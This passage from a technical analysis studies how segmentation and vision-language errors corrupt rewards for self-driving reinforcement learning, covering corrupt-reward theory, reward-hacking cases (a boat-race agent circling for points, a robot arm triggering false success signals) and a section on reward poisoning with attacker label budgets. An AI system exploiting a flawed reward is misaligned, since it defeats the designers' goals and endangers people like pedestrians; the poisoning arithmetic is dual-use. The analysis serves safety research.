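The reward that Asodia and colleagues designed uses the mask mainly to set a yes-or-no safety switch. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian who is standing on the road 20 m ahead. Let the weight on speed, $\mu$, and the weight on danger, $\zeta$, both be 0.1, and leave out the smoothness term and the tiny constant $\epsilon$. The formula then gives these rewards for one frame:

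| Speed of the car | Pedestrian in the mask (switch on) | Pedestrian missing (switch off) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s (29 km/h) | −0.32 | +0.80 |
| 4 m/s | −0.08 | +0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing from 8 to 4 m/s raises the reward by 0.24 when the mask is correct, but lowers it by 0.40 when the mask misses the pedestrian. A learner that received only the rewards computed from the faulty mask would have an incentive to accelerate towards the pedestrian.

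The size of the error is the difference between the two columns,

$$\Delta r = \mu v + \frac{\zeta v^2}{\epsilon + d},$$

which grows with speed and with closeness. It is zero when the car stands still, so a missed pedestrian does no harm to the reward of a stationary frame. At 8 m/s and 5 m from the pedestrian, the correct reward would be −1.28. The wrong one would still be +0.80, because the distance does not enter the formula at all once the switch is off.

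As printed, the formula also multiplies the fixed penalty for hitting the pedestrian by the switch $c_t$, so a collision with a person whom the mask omits incurs no penalty, even in a simulator that records the impact exactly. DriveVLM-RL avoids this because its collision penalty replaces the rest of the reward regardless of what the detector found.

Missing the crossing could also turn the switch off, even if the network detects the pedestrian. In the trajectory that Asodia and colleagues plot, a pedestrian on the road adds 1 to the total risk and a crossing hidden behind a van adds 0.5. If the scaled sigmoid reaches its cut-off at a total below 1, the pedestrian alone keeps the switch on and a mistake about the crossing changes nothing. If the cut-off requires a total above 1, the switch stays on only when the network detects both. A network could then segment the pedestrian perfectly,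 mistake the crossing's worn stripes for plain road, and still turn the penalty into a reward.

Mistaking the road at a pedestrian's feet for pavement has a similar effect, since it lowers the person's risk from high to low. The method takes the majority label of ten pixels, which protects well against scattered mistakes. If each of ten road pixels had an independent 20 per cent chance of being labelled pavement, pavement would be the majority in about one frame in 157. But errors between surfaces are rarely independent. When snow or a worn kerb makes a whole patch look like pavement, all ten pixels change together, so a 20 per cent pixel error rate makes the majority label wrong 20 per cent of the time.

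### How balanced noise becomes a one-sided error

A cut-off in the reward prevents segmentation noise from averaging out over thousands of frames, even when the noise is as often too high as too low. In a dangerous frame, the total should be above the cut-off, which keeps the reward low. An error that makes the scene look even more dangerous leaves the reward unchanged. The reward changes only if an error pushes the total below the cut-off, and then it rises.

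Treat the total risk as a continuous number, and suppose that a dangerous frame lies 0.5 above the cut-off while the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise then turns the switch off in about 16 per cent of such frames. At 8 m/s and 20 m the average reward becomes

$$0.84 \times (-0.32) + 0.16 \times 0.80 \approx -0.14,$$

instead of −0.32. Every error that altered the reward was a false-safe error, although the noise itself had no direction.

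In safe frames, the same noise can only produce false alarms, so it lowers the reward. If a dataset had equal numbers of safe and dangerous frames at similar speeds, the two effects would roughly cancel in the average reward. The average would then look normal even though the reward gap between safe and dangerous driving had narrowed.

The errors also move the speed that earns the most. If the switch fails in a share $p$ of otherwise identical dangerous frames, the average reward at speed $v$ is

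$$\bar r(v) = p\,\mu v - (1-p)\frac{\zeta v^2}{d}, \qquad v_{\text{best}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mu d}{2\zeta}.$$

With no errors the best speed is zero. With $p$ at 16 per cent and the pedestrian 20 m away, it is 1.9 m/s, roughly a brisk walk. At 50 per cent it is 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. (This looks at one frame alone. A policy also takes account of what its actions lead to.)

Those figures assume that failures occur at random among frames that look alike. If the network always misses people in dark coats at dusk, $p$ is 1 for those frames, and more footage will not produce the correct penalty.

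### Lost pixels and estimated distance

When the switch stays on, an error in the mask can still distort the reward by changing the estimated distance. On real footage, this distance comes from the pinhole relation $D = Hf_c/h$, where $h$ is the height of the figure in the image. For a person of height $H = 1.7$ m and a focal length $f_c$ of 1,000 pixels, a figure 50 pixels tall gives a distance of 34 m. If the mask misses ten pixels of that height, the estimate rises to 42.5 m.

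The speed penalty divides by the distance, so it falls by a fifth. At 8 m/s it drops from 0.19 to 0.15, a change of 0.04. If nothing else in the scene kept the switch on, losing the whole figure would turn it off and move the reward from −0.19 to +0.80, a change of 0.99. Losing five times as many pixels would therefore change the reward about 26 times as much.

Putting the distance estimate into the penalty shows why this part of the formula is fairly forgiving:

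$$\frac{\zeta v^2}{D} = \frac{\zeta v^2}{H f_c}\, h.$$

The penalty is proportional to the height in pixels. An outline ten pixels too tall adds as much penalty as one ten pixels too short removes, so balanced errors average out. They would not average out if the reward used the distance directly, because the two outlines give distances of 28.3 m and 42.5 m, which average 35.4 m rather than the true 34 m.

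A mask with every pixel labelled correctly can also give the wrong distance. A 1.2 m tall child standing 20 m away is 60 pixels tall in the image. The formula uses an adult's height, so it gives a distance of 28.3 m, which cuts the penalty by 29 per cent. If a parked van hides the lower half of an adult, $h$ halves, the estimated distance doubles and the penalty halves.

The formula has another gap when no pedestrian is visible. The risk rule can turn the switch on because a crossing is hidden or a pedestrian has just vanished, the situations the method was built for. In the simulator, the record still supplies the distance to the hidden person. In real footage, there is no visible pedestrian to measure, so $h$ is zero, the estimated distance is infinite and the speed penalty disappears. Applied as written, the formula then gives a reward of about zero for driving fast past the hidden crossing.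 The car loses its reward for speed, which is some deterrent, but it gets no penalty.

### Stretching a narrow range of scores

VLM-RL's reward doesn't use a segmentation mask, but its formula shows how rescaling a score can magnify a perception error. Huang and colleagues map a range of 0.03 in CLIP's raw score onto the full range of target speeds, from zero to the maximum. This multiplies any error in the raw score by $1/0.03$, or about 33, so an error of 0.01 moves the target speed by a third of the maximum.

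In the earlier example, cosine similarities of 0.20 to the clear-road sentence and 0.22 to the collision sentence gave a target of two thirds of top speed. If CLIP's second similarity had been 0.02 lower, at 0.20, the target would have been top speed. The speed factor for a car already at top speed would then have risen from two thirds to 1.

(The paper's pseudocode prints a different step in one place, one minus the clipped score. That would keep the target between 100 and 103 per cent of top speed whatever CLIP found. It is presumably a misprint, since the main text and a second listing both have the stretched version, but it shows how much depends on one line.)

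An error doesn't change the target speed when the score is far enough outside the clipping range. The largest CLIP model scored the side collision at about −0.14, so an error of 0.1 in either direction would still have left the target at zero. The smallest scored it at about −0.02, which after stretching gives a target of a third of top speed while the two cars are in contact.

Clipping at the ends of the range acts like the cut-off in the mask-based reward. In a scene whose true score is exactly −0.03, an error of −0.01 has no effect because the score is clipped, but an error of +0.01 raises the target to a third of top speed. If the two errors are equally common, the average target is a sixth of top speed instead of zero.

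To show that their reward is robust, Huang and colleagues prove that if the scene changes by a small amount $\delta$, the raw score changes by at most $K|\delta|$, where $K$ combines how strongly the image responds to the scene with how strongly CLIP's output responds to the image. They give no value for $K$, and the bound applies to the score before the stretch, which can multiply any change by 33. They also prove that the full reward changes smoothly, but give no figure for how fast it can change. A bound on small changes also doesn't help much when a pedestrian appears in one frame and not in the next.

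They also argue that using two sentences adds protection, because a disturbance that distorts one similarity may not affect the other. This holds for some disturbances, such as one that raises both similarities equally and so cancels out in the difference. But real changes in the scene can cancel in the same way, as when the car ran off the road and both similarities fell together.

### A detector that fails to call the larger model

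DriveVLM-RL rescales its scores by a smaller factor. Huang and colleagues give example limits of −0.1 and 0.2, which are ten times as far apart, so an error of 0.01 moves the target speed by only a thirtieth of top speed. The gate is the weak point, because a missed pedestrian can keep it from calling the larger model, which removes the whole dynamic term from the reward.

A missed detection raises the target speed by as much as the dynamic score would have lowered it. Suppose the static score is −0.01 and the larger model's description of a crossing pedestrian would have produced a dynamic score of −0.09. The sum, −0.10, gives a target speed of zero. The missed detection removes the dynamic term, which raises the target to 30 per cent of top speed. If CLIP had scored the description as only a slightly better match than the sentence about a clear road, with a dynamic score of, say, −0.03,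 the missed detection would have raised the target from 20 per cent to 30.

How often the gate opens depends heavily on the detector. Huang and colleagues ran three sizes of YOLOv8 on four recorded episodes. In one episode of 142 frames, the smallest version opened the gate in 33.8 per cent of frames and the middle version in 45.8 per cent. The smallest version also missed a distant pedestrian in one example and mistook a fire hydrant for a person in others, which is partly why the team chose the middle version. They counted detections without checking them against a record of which pedestrians were present, so the comparison does not show what share of pedestrians each version found.

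A false detection does less harm than a missed one, since it only sends the frame to the larger model. That model can also be wrong. When the team removed the gate and sent it every frame, it sometimes responded to a clear road with a warning that a vehicle might suddenly appear.

The theorem that the gated signal keeps at least the share $\rho$ of the full signal assumes that the signal is never negative in critical states. In the team's plots, the dynamic reward turns sharply negative when a cyclist blocks the lane or cuts across, as it should to warn of danger. The theorem therefore does not limit the damage from missed detections.

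When the penalty is negative, the theorem's lower bound guarantees nothing useful. If the full penalty averages −0.10 and the detector catches 80 per cent of critical states, the inequality only requires the gated average to be −0.08 or higher, so an average of zero, meaning no penalty at all, would satisfy it. Restating the theorem in terms of the penalty's size would fix this, but only if the detector does not tend to miss the most dangerous cases.

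### Errors of the mask and errors of the rule

Some of these failures start in the vision model and others in the rule that turns its output into a score. Let $m$ be the correct mask for an image, $f(x)$ the predicted one, and $\hat R$ the reward formula. With the speed and the action left out for brevity, the total error splits into two parts:

$$\hat R(f(x)) - R(s) = \underbrace{\hat R(f(x)) - \hat R(m)}_{\text{error of the mask}} + \underbrace{\hat R(m) - R(s)}_{\text{error of the rule}}.$$

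Labeling every pixel correctly would remove the first part but not the second. The second part includes the child mistaken for a distant adult. It also includes errors from the occlusion test that Asodia and colleagues use, which looks for a crossing and a large number of vehicle pixels in the same image. A row of parked cars well away from the crossing can satisfy that test without hiding anyone.

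Errors in the segmentation network and the counting rule can cancel. If road markings at the pedestrian's feet made the counting rule fail in the A2D2 frame described earlier, a less accurate network that labelled the markings as plain road would have produced the right count and a better reward. Replacing that network with a more accurate one would bring the mistake back.

People are also likely to cross where the road is painted. In the simulator, too, the stripes of a zebra crossing do not belong to the road class. The rule still gave a high risk to pedestrians on the crossing in the simulated trajectory, so enough road pixels must have remained around their feet. The paper describes the sampled pixels once as lying along the pedestrian's border and once as lying below the pedestrian. The number of paint pixels included in the sample depends on which description is correct.

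### Comparing the switch with a human annotator

The A2D2 comparison is the one place where these rewards meet real images and a human judgement. The counts that Asodia and colleagues published for its 1,315 frames give this table, with the first entry worked out from the 28.9 per cent agreement on unsafe frames:

| | Annotator: unsafe | Annotator: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method: unsafe | 92 | 235 | 327 |
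| Method: safe | 226 | 762 | 988 |
| Total | 318 | 997 | 1,315 |

The method's labels matched the annotator's on 854 frames, or 65 per cent. A method that never flagged anything would have matched on 76 per cent, because most frames were safe.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of flagging. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here

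$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.649 - 0.630}{1 - 0.630} \approx 0.05.$$

The method flagged 327 frames, including 92 of the 318 that the annotator marked unsafe. Flagging 327 frames at random would have caught about 79. Because the frames come from continuous drives and neighbouring frames look much alike, the difference of 13 could easily be due to chance.

The total of 341 flagged frames in the paper's text is 14 more than the total in the table, but the difference hardly matters for the conclusion. Kappa would be about 0.10 if all 14 were agreed frames and about 0.04 if they were all extra false alarms.

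The rewards may have come from A2D2's annotated masks, so a kappa this low does not show that the U-Net segmented the images badly. With those masks, the disagreement came from the rule, the human annotator or mistakes in the dataset's labels. If the rewards came from the U-Net, which the paper reports training only on simulated images, the disagreement also reflects any accuracy the network lost on photographs.

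Part of the disagreement arose because the annotator and the rule used different criteria. The annotator marked a frame as unsafe when a pedestrian was crossing or about to cross, or when caution seemed necessary for some other reason. The rule assigns a low risk to a person on the pavement, whether that person is waiting to step out or walking away from the road, and Asodia and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores direction and speed. Some of the 226 frames that the method passed as safe probably show people waiting at the kerb, and a perfect mask would not have changed the outcome for those frames.

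The annotator also made mistakes. The frame with the overlooked pedestrian behind a road sign is one of the 235 counted as false alarms, and there may be others like it. But even if half of the 235 flags marked real hazards that the annotator had missed, kappa would rise only to about 0.37, because the 226 hazard frames that were not flagged would still count as misses.

In the frame with the road sign, the car was stopped in traffic. At zero speed the formula returns the same reward with the switch on or off, so detecting the pedestrian did not change it.

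## What a learning driver does with a wrong reward

A wrong reward changes the learned policy when it changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Reinforcement learning compares actions by their expected return, the average total reward that follows an action. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 for every time step. An error that leaves the order of the returns intact slows training at worst.

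### Noise that averages out

Suppose each observed reward is the true reward $r_t$ plus a random error $\varepsilon_t$ whose average is zero in every scene and for every action. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t + \varepsilon_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

so every policy keeps its expected return and the best policy stays the best. Most learning methods allow for noise of this kind, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, point out.

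Noise slows learning. In the invented crossing from the previous section, a pedestrian is on the road 20 m ahead and the car has only two possible actions. Driving at 8 m/s earns −0.32 per frame and driving at 4 m/s earns −0.08, so the slower action is better by 0.24. Without noise, one try of each would show this. With noise that has a standard deviation of 1, the faster action still has the higher average about 30 per cent of the time after ten tries of each. This falls to about 4 per cent after 100 tries and about one in 3,000 after 400. Halving the difference between the two rewards would quadruple the number of tries needed for the same confidence.

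An error with a non-zero average can also be harmless if it is the same everywhere and every drive lasts equally long. But drives often differ in length, because a collision usually ends the drive. If a permanent false alarm subtracted 0.1 from the reward in each of 1,000 remaining frames, finishing the drive would lose 100 points (ignoring the discount), and an early crash with a penalty of 50 would lose fewer.

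### Errors tied to a scene

Segmentation errors mostly do not average out, because they come from the scene. Let the model miss the pedestrian at the crossing in a share $p$ of frames. A missed pedestrian turns the reward into +0.80 at 8 m/s and +0.40 at 4 m/s, so the average rewards are

$$\bar r(8) = -0.32 + 1.12\,p, \qquad \bar r(4) = -0.08 + 0.48\,p.$$

The two are equal at $p = 0.375$. Below that, the slower action still wins, but by less. At $p = 0.2$ the lead has shrunk from 0.24 to 0.11, and with the same noise as before the learner would need between four and five times as many tries to find it. Above 37.5 per cent the faster action wins, and more data only makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. (The threshold exists only because this car has just two speeds to choose from.)

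So far $p$ has been a fixed property of the vision model. In practice the policy partly controls it, because its actions determine what the camera sees. Say the model misses the pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames when the car hangs back, and in 70 per cent when it follows closely behind a van. The average rewards are then:

| | Hanging back | Close behind the van |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | −0.21 | +0.46 |
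| 4 m/s | −0.03 | +0.26 |

Driving fast behind the van now gets the highest reward, although its true reward is −0.32, the lowest in the example. The policy can learn this behaviour without representing the segmentation model or its weaknesses. Training makes high-reward actions more frequent, and here the high reward comes from the vision error.

This also undermines tests of the vision model done before the policy is trained. If the original drivers hung back 90 per cent of the time, the vision model would have a miss rate of 16 per cent on their footage but 70 per cent on the trained policy's.

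A separate collision penalty from a simulator can counteract the wrong reward, but it has to be large. Suppose the model misses the pedestrian throughout a two-second window at ten frames per second. Driving at 8 m/s then earns 8 points more than driving at 4 m/s. If the faster car hits the pedestrian one time in ten and the slower car never does, the penalty must exceed 80 points to make slowing down worthwhile.

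### The corrupt-reward decision process

Everitt and colleagues put this problem into a general form. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rules for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward for each state. Their version adds a corruption function $C$, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward that the learner observes:

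$$R_{\text{observed}}(s) = C_s\big(R_{\text{true}}(s)\big).$$

In a perception-based reward, $C$ covers every step from the street scene to the reward value, including the camera, the mask and the formula. Because $C$ depends on the state, it can leave the reward at one crossing unchanged and turn the penalty at another into a positive reward. The paper's examples come from outside driving. In a boat-racing game, a trained agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. In an imagined example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

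"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, which is the true reward the best policy would have collected minus the true reward the learner's policy collected. By its "no free lunch" theorem, if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

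The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the mirror world replaces each true reward r with 1 − r. Suppose the learner observes 0.9 for driving on past a crossing and 0.2 for stopping. In one world these are the true rewards. In the mirror world the true rewards are 0.1 and 0.8, but the corruption function converts them to 0.9 and 0.2, so the learner receives the same data in both. If it always drives on, it loses 0.7 per step in the mirror world, and if it always stops, it loses 0.7 per step in the first. Flipping a coin limits the expected loss to 0.35 per step in either world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

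The result depends heavily on the assumption that every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues say the result is unsurprising, since this assumption removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. Driving engineers know more than this assumption allows for, such as that segmentation models rarely invert a clear daytime scene and often lose distant people in fog. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility of learning from masks, but it shows that such knowledge must come from somewhere other than the rewards, because no amount of reward data can reveal which rewards are wrong.

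Their next result is more troubling, since it grants the learner several advantages. At most $q$ states are corrupt, where $q$ can be as small as two, and the designers may have certified some states as safe. The learner can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. High rewards are also common among the $n$ uncertified states, at least half of which must have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Even so, there are sets of possible worlds in which the average regret per step approaches

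$$1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

With 100 uncertified states this is 0.99 out of a possible 1, although only two states are corrupt. After exploring, the learner settles on the state that looks best and stays there. In the worst case, that state is actually the poorest, and the best state looks poor. A more careful learner, which treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, does equally badly under almost any prior beliefs, because it too settles on one state and has no data to check whether that state is good.

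This is why a low average error rate is weak reassurance. An optimiser visits some states far more often than others, so it can spend nearly all of its time in two bad states out of a hundred. But the proof assumes the learner can stay in the corrupt state forever, which Everitt and colleagues concede is rarely possible outside toy problems. A car collects the wrong reward at a crossing for a few seconds and then has to drive on, so its losses depend on how often its route and driving style bring it back to such scenes.

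### A robot arm that collected rewards without finishing

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm on an assembly task with a nut. The only reward came from a general vision-language model, which received the camera images and a written instruction and output yes or no for whether the arm had succeeded. The simulator recorded true success, but the learner never received that record.

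Averaged over five training runs, the reward from the vision-language model rose while true success stayed at zero, so the reward curve alone would have made training look successful. The model often signaled success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the policy learned to produce those moments.

Gumbsch and colleagues blame the undeserved rewards. Their illustrations also show the opposite mistake, a finished assembly that the model failed to recognise, so this experiment alone does not separate the two kinds of error. The study also doesn't involve driving, and its yes-or-no reward for a finished task gives the learner far less information than a driving reward computed at every frame.

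### Undeserved rewards and missing rewards

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, did try to separate them. (This is a different group from the one behind VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL, despite the shared surname.) They used three games: *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notoriously hard Atari game; Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft; and Minigrid, in which an agent moves around a simple grid and handles objects. The games reward the agent only for reaching a goal. The researchers added a vision-language model that rewarded the agent for behaviour resembling what a written list of instructions described.

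The vision-language rewards lowered the agents' scores. Compared with an agent rewarded for visiting unfamiliar situations, an agent with no extra reward scored 28 per cent lower on average over the three games, and two agents with vision-language rewards scored 41 and 49 per cent lower. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues used exact knowledge of the game to build an artificial reward, then damaged it in two ways. One version left out some of the rewards for reaching the listed subgoals. The other kept them all but added small one-off rewards of 0.1 at places scattered over the map. The added rewards reduced the final score more than the missing ones did. This comparison is only suggestive, because the damage is a percentage of the rewarding states in the first version and of the map in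 the second, so equal percentages do not necessarily mean equal amounts of error.

Their theory gives a reason for the difference. It borrows a bound from earlier work on learning with rough estimates of future reward. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest future reward attainable from state $s$, and $h(s)$ the estimate of it that the extra rewards imply. The loss that a bad estimate causes is at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma \left( \mathbb{E}_{\text{best}} \sum_{t \ge 1} (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - h(s_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{own}} \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t) - \tilde V^*(s_t)\big] \right),$$

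where $\beta$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1 and $\tilde V^*$ is the counterpart of $V^*$ once the extra rewards are part of the task. The first average runs along the path of the best policy, and the second along the learner's own path. An estimate that is too low therefore adds to the bound only where the best policy would go. One that is too high adds to it wherever the learner goes, and the learner tends to go where rewards are high. Since this is an upper limit on the loss, it shows that undeserved rewards can do more damage, not that they always will. Huang and colleagues also caution that their games have extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the effect.

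### The same comparison in driving formulas

In driving, an undeserved reward is usually a false-safe error, and the counterpart of a missing reward is a false alarm. How much each matters depends on the formula. For the mask-based reward that Asodia and colleagues designed, missing the pedestrian in 16 per cent of otherwise identical frames moved the best speed from zero to 1.9 m/s. The mirror case is a clear road on which the mask shows a pedestrian, 20 m ahead, who does not exist. If this happens in a share $q$ of frames, the same invented weights give a best speed of

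$$v_{\text{best}} = \frac{1-q}{q} \cdot 10 \ \text{m/s}.$$

At $q = 10$ per cent this is 90 m/s, far above any speed limit, so the phantom has no effect on the best speed. A car limited to 8 m/s would slow down only if phantoms appeared in more than about 56 per cent of frames. Phantoms have so little effect at low speeds because the danger penalty depends on the square of the speed and is almost nil for a slow car, while the reward for speed rises from the first metre per second.

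The formula in DriveVLM-RL behaves differently, because its reward falls in proportion to the car's distance from a target speed. The speed that minimises the average distance from a set of targets is their median. In an example from the previous section, a detected pedestrian gave a target of zero and a missed one gave 30 per cent of top speed. With this formula, the best speed stays at zero as long as the detector misses the pedestrian in fewer than half of the frames that look alike. Past the halfway mark it jumps to 30 per cent. Occasional errors in either direction do nothing to the best speed, and frequent ones change it completely. (This again considers one kind of frame in isolation.)

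If the vision models wrongly rated every street as dangerous, the target speed would be zero everywhere, and a parked car would earn the full speed factor on every frame. Huang and colleagues end a training drive when the car has stayed below 1 km/h for too long. This discourages parking, because the frame-by-frame reward is never negative and ending the drive early means losing future reward. But a car creeping along at 2 km/h would avoid the cut-off and still earn nearly all the reward.

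DriveVLM-RL's results in CARLA do not suggest that its vision-language models misjudged the scenes on such a scale. It had the highest success rate of the methods compared, and its collision severity was 1.75 km/h, against 10.09 km/h for the strongest rival based on a vision-language model. In another test, the explicit collision penalty was removed, so the policy had to learn caution from the vision-based score. Collision rates stayed low, and the policy hit vulnerable road users less often than any other method under the same conditions. This is evidence that a vision-based reward can provide a safety signal without the simulator's collision record. But because the easiest way to avoid collisions is to hardly move, collision rates in a test like this should be read alongside the distance covered.

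### Three sets of labels in CARLA

The closest thing to a direct driving comparison comes from Asodia and colleagues, who trained policies on the same 100 recorded CARLA episodes with three different sets of reward labels. The first set came from their own mask-based formula. The second gave every frame in 50 randomly chosen episodes a reward of zero and used CARLA's rewards for the other 50. The third came from the vision-language model VideoLLaMA3.

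They trained three offline algorithms on each set. All three guard against actions that the recordings do not cover. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of such actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates values only from recorded actions and then imitates the better ones. Behavioral proximal policy optimization (BPPO) starts from a policy that copies the recorded driving and improves it while limiting how far it strays.

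Each trained policy drove 100 test episodes per condition towards a zebra crossing behind a parked vehicle. A smaller vehicle hid the crossing partly, and a large van hid it fully. The densest traffic had 50 pedestrians, of whom 40 per cent were running and 30 per cent crossed unexpectedly. The table gives the results for that traffic, with the partly hidden crossing before the fully hidden one. A timeout means the car failed to reach the goal in time.

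| Algorithm | Labels | Collisions (%) | Timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPPO | Mask-based | 10 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| BPPO | Half zero | 9 / 11 | 0 / 0 |
| BPPO | Vision-language model | 33 / 40 | 0 / 2 |
| IQL | Mask-based | 2 / 3 | 0 / 6 |
| IQL | Half zero | 3 / 0 | 2 / 11 |
| IQL | Vision-language model | 3 / 6 | 2 / 17 |
| CQL | Mask-based | 1 / 0 | 12 / 58 |
| CQL | Half zero | 0 / 1 | 9 / 61 |
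| CQL | Vision-language model | 1 / 3 | 4 / 40 |

With BPPO, collisions rose from 9 or 10 per cent under mask-based labels to between 33 and 40 per cent under the vision-language model's labels, a gap far too wide to be due to chance in 100 test drives. The car also stopped closer to the crossing, at about 1.1 m instead of about 3 m. In medium traffic, collisions rose similarly, from 5 to 6 per cent under mask-based labels to 32 to 34 per cent under the model's labels.

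IQL and CQL collided in no more than 7 per cent of drives in any traffic, whatever the labels. With IQL, the vision-language model's labels mainly made the car stall, and timeouts at the fully hidden crossing rose from 6 to 17 per cent. With CQL, the same labels led to fewer timeouts than the mask-based ones and a higher success rate, 57 against 42 per cent. The same flawed labels therefore made the car drive recklessly with one algorithm, hesitantly with another and somewhat better than before with a third, so nobody could have predicted its behaviour from the labels alone.

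Asodia and colleagues conclude that BPPO tends to drive aggressively and that the vision-language labels made this worse, but their experiment does not isolate the cause. One possible cause is that the labels cluster around a few negative values. BPPO favours actions that did better than average for the situation, and labels that rate most dangerous moments about equally do little to steer it towards the less dangerous action.

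None of the nine combinations used CARLA's exact reward for all 100 episodes, so the table cannot show how much the mask errors affected the results. In every combination, the masks also amplified the parts of the policy's input image that contained pedestrians, crossings and vehicles. Some of the collisions may therefore come from the policy's input while driving rather than from the labels.

### Why zeros did little damage

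In dense traffic, replacing half of all rewards with zero led to collision rates within three points of those with mask-based labels for all three algorithms. Asodia and colleagues took the idea from earlier work by other researchers, who had tested it mainly on robots that walk or handle objects. That work found that a small labelled dataset could make a larger unlabelled one useful if the unlabelled data received rewards of zero.

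The recorded driving explains some of this tolerance. An offline algorithm that avoids unfamiliar actions stays close to what the recorded driver did. If that driver usually stopped for pedestrians, the learned policy will usually stop too, even when the reward gives it little reason to. A reward that wrongly favors speeding past a pedestrian has less influence when hardly any drivers in the recordings did so. An online learner lacks this protection because it can try speeding and receive the wrong reward.

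The zeros were also an unusually mild error. The researchers assigned them to episodes at random, which on average halves the reward of every action in every scene and doesn't change how the actions rank. At the invented crossing, −0.32 and −0.08 become −0.16 and −0.04, and slowing down still has the higher reward. A segmentation model that misses pedestrians in the dark changes the reward only in dark scenes with pedestrians, where it can reverse the ranking. The good results with half-zero labels are weak evidence about how a driver would learn from that kind of error.

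Half-zero labels also had drawbacks. Average reward kept fluctuating throughout training for IQL and CQL, whereas BPPO was hardly affected. In medium traffic with the crossing fully hidden, IQL succeeded in 93 per cent of drives with mask-based labels and 85 per cent with half-zero labels. CQL's success rate fell from 66 to 53 per cent, mostly because of timeouts. Comparing collision rates alone would miss this hesitation.

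### A wrong view with a true reward

Grabowsky and colleagues studied the effect of faulty perception when the reward is correct. Their simulated car had to drive 150 m along a straight CARLA road as fast as possible behind other vehicles that braked periodically. It received a coarse top-down map of 4 by 25 cells, from which the researchers could delete vehicles. The reward always came from the simulator's exact record. Speed towards the goal earned points, with more given early in the drive. Arriving added 100 points, and a collision or taking too long subtracted 50.

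A car trained with a complete map usually finished. When the researchers deleted the vehicle directly ahead from the map, the car collided every time. It had learned that an empty map means a free road, which had been true throughout its training.

Another car trained with vehicles that vanished from its map and reappeared, in random combinations that changed every 50 to 400 time steps. Hitting a vehicle missing from the map still reduced its reward by 50 points. Because the road could be occupied even when the map was empty, the car learned to drive more slowly, brake more often and keep a greater distance on average. With a complete map, it finished about 70 per cent of its drives. When the vehicle ahead was missing from the map, the car still either collided or waited until time ran out, despite its caution.

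A third car trained under the same conditions but also received a signal showing which vehicles were missing from the map at that moment. It braked less than the second car in every test, and it moved closer to the vehicle ahead when the signal showed that the map was complete. In tests where the deletions changed, it finished a third of its drives. The signal was always correct, which no real uncertainty estimate can be.

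When vehicles vanished from the policy's view, this driver became more careful because it still lost points for crashing. If the reward is also computed from perception, the same omission can remove the penalty, leaving the policy no reason to become careful. This comparison is between different studies, though. Grabowsky and colleagues' road had no pedestrians, and they did not train a car whose reward also came from the damaged map. That experiment would test the point directly and need few changes to their set-up.

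### Deliberately poisoned rewards

In reward poisoning, an attacker alters the rewards in the training data to make a policy drive badly. How much damage the attacker can do depends on the limits they face. If training finds the policy with the highest observed return, a few bounds on the damage follow from the definitions alone.

If the attacker can change each reward by at most $\varepsilon$, no policy's observed return differs from its true return by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The chosen policy can gain that much from the attack and the best policy can lose that much, so

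$$\text{loss in true return} \ \le\ \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 2 points, compared with the 80 points earned by driving steadily at 8 m/s on a clear road. But removing a pedestrian from the mask changes the reward at the invented crossing by 1.12, which raises the bound to 224 points and makes it too loose to be useful. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming a small cap on the error as a simplification, but rejected it because all of their examples violate it too.

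A better bound takes account of where the altered rewards are. If an attacker changes rewards by up to $\Delta$ in a set of scenes $B$ and nowhere else, then

$$\text{loss in true return} \ \le\ \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}\,\big[d_{\text{best}}(B) + d_{\text{learned}}(B)\big],$$

where $d$ is the share of (discounted) time that each policy spends in those scenes. If the attacker only raises rewards, the first share drops out and the loss depends on how much time the learned policy spends there. If the attacker only lowers them, the second drops out. This is the same asymmetry as in the bound that Huang and colleagues used for their games. With $\Delta = 1.12$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, raised rewards in scenes that take up 1 per cent of the learned policy's time cost at most 1.1 points. If the policy can arrange to spend 30 per cent of its time there, the limit rises to 34.

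In a fixed dataset, the difficulty of an attack depends on how many labels the attacker has to change. To make 8 m/s look better than 4 m/s at the crossing, the attacker has to raise the average reward of the fast frames by slightly more than 0.24. Changing a label from −0.32 to +0.80 raises that frame's reward by 1.12, so the attacker has to change about 21 per cent of the fast frames' labels. This is less than the 37.5 per cent at which random misses had the same effect, because the attacker can leave the slow frames alone. The attack takes 215 altered labels if the dataset holds 1,000 fast frames of that kind of scene, and three if it holds ten.

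## How rare events distort a learned reward

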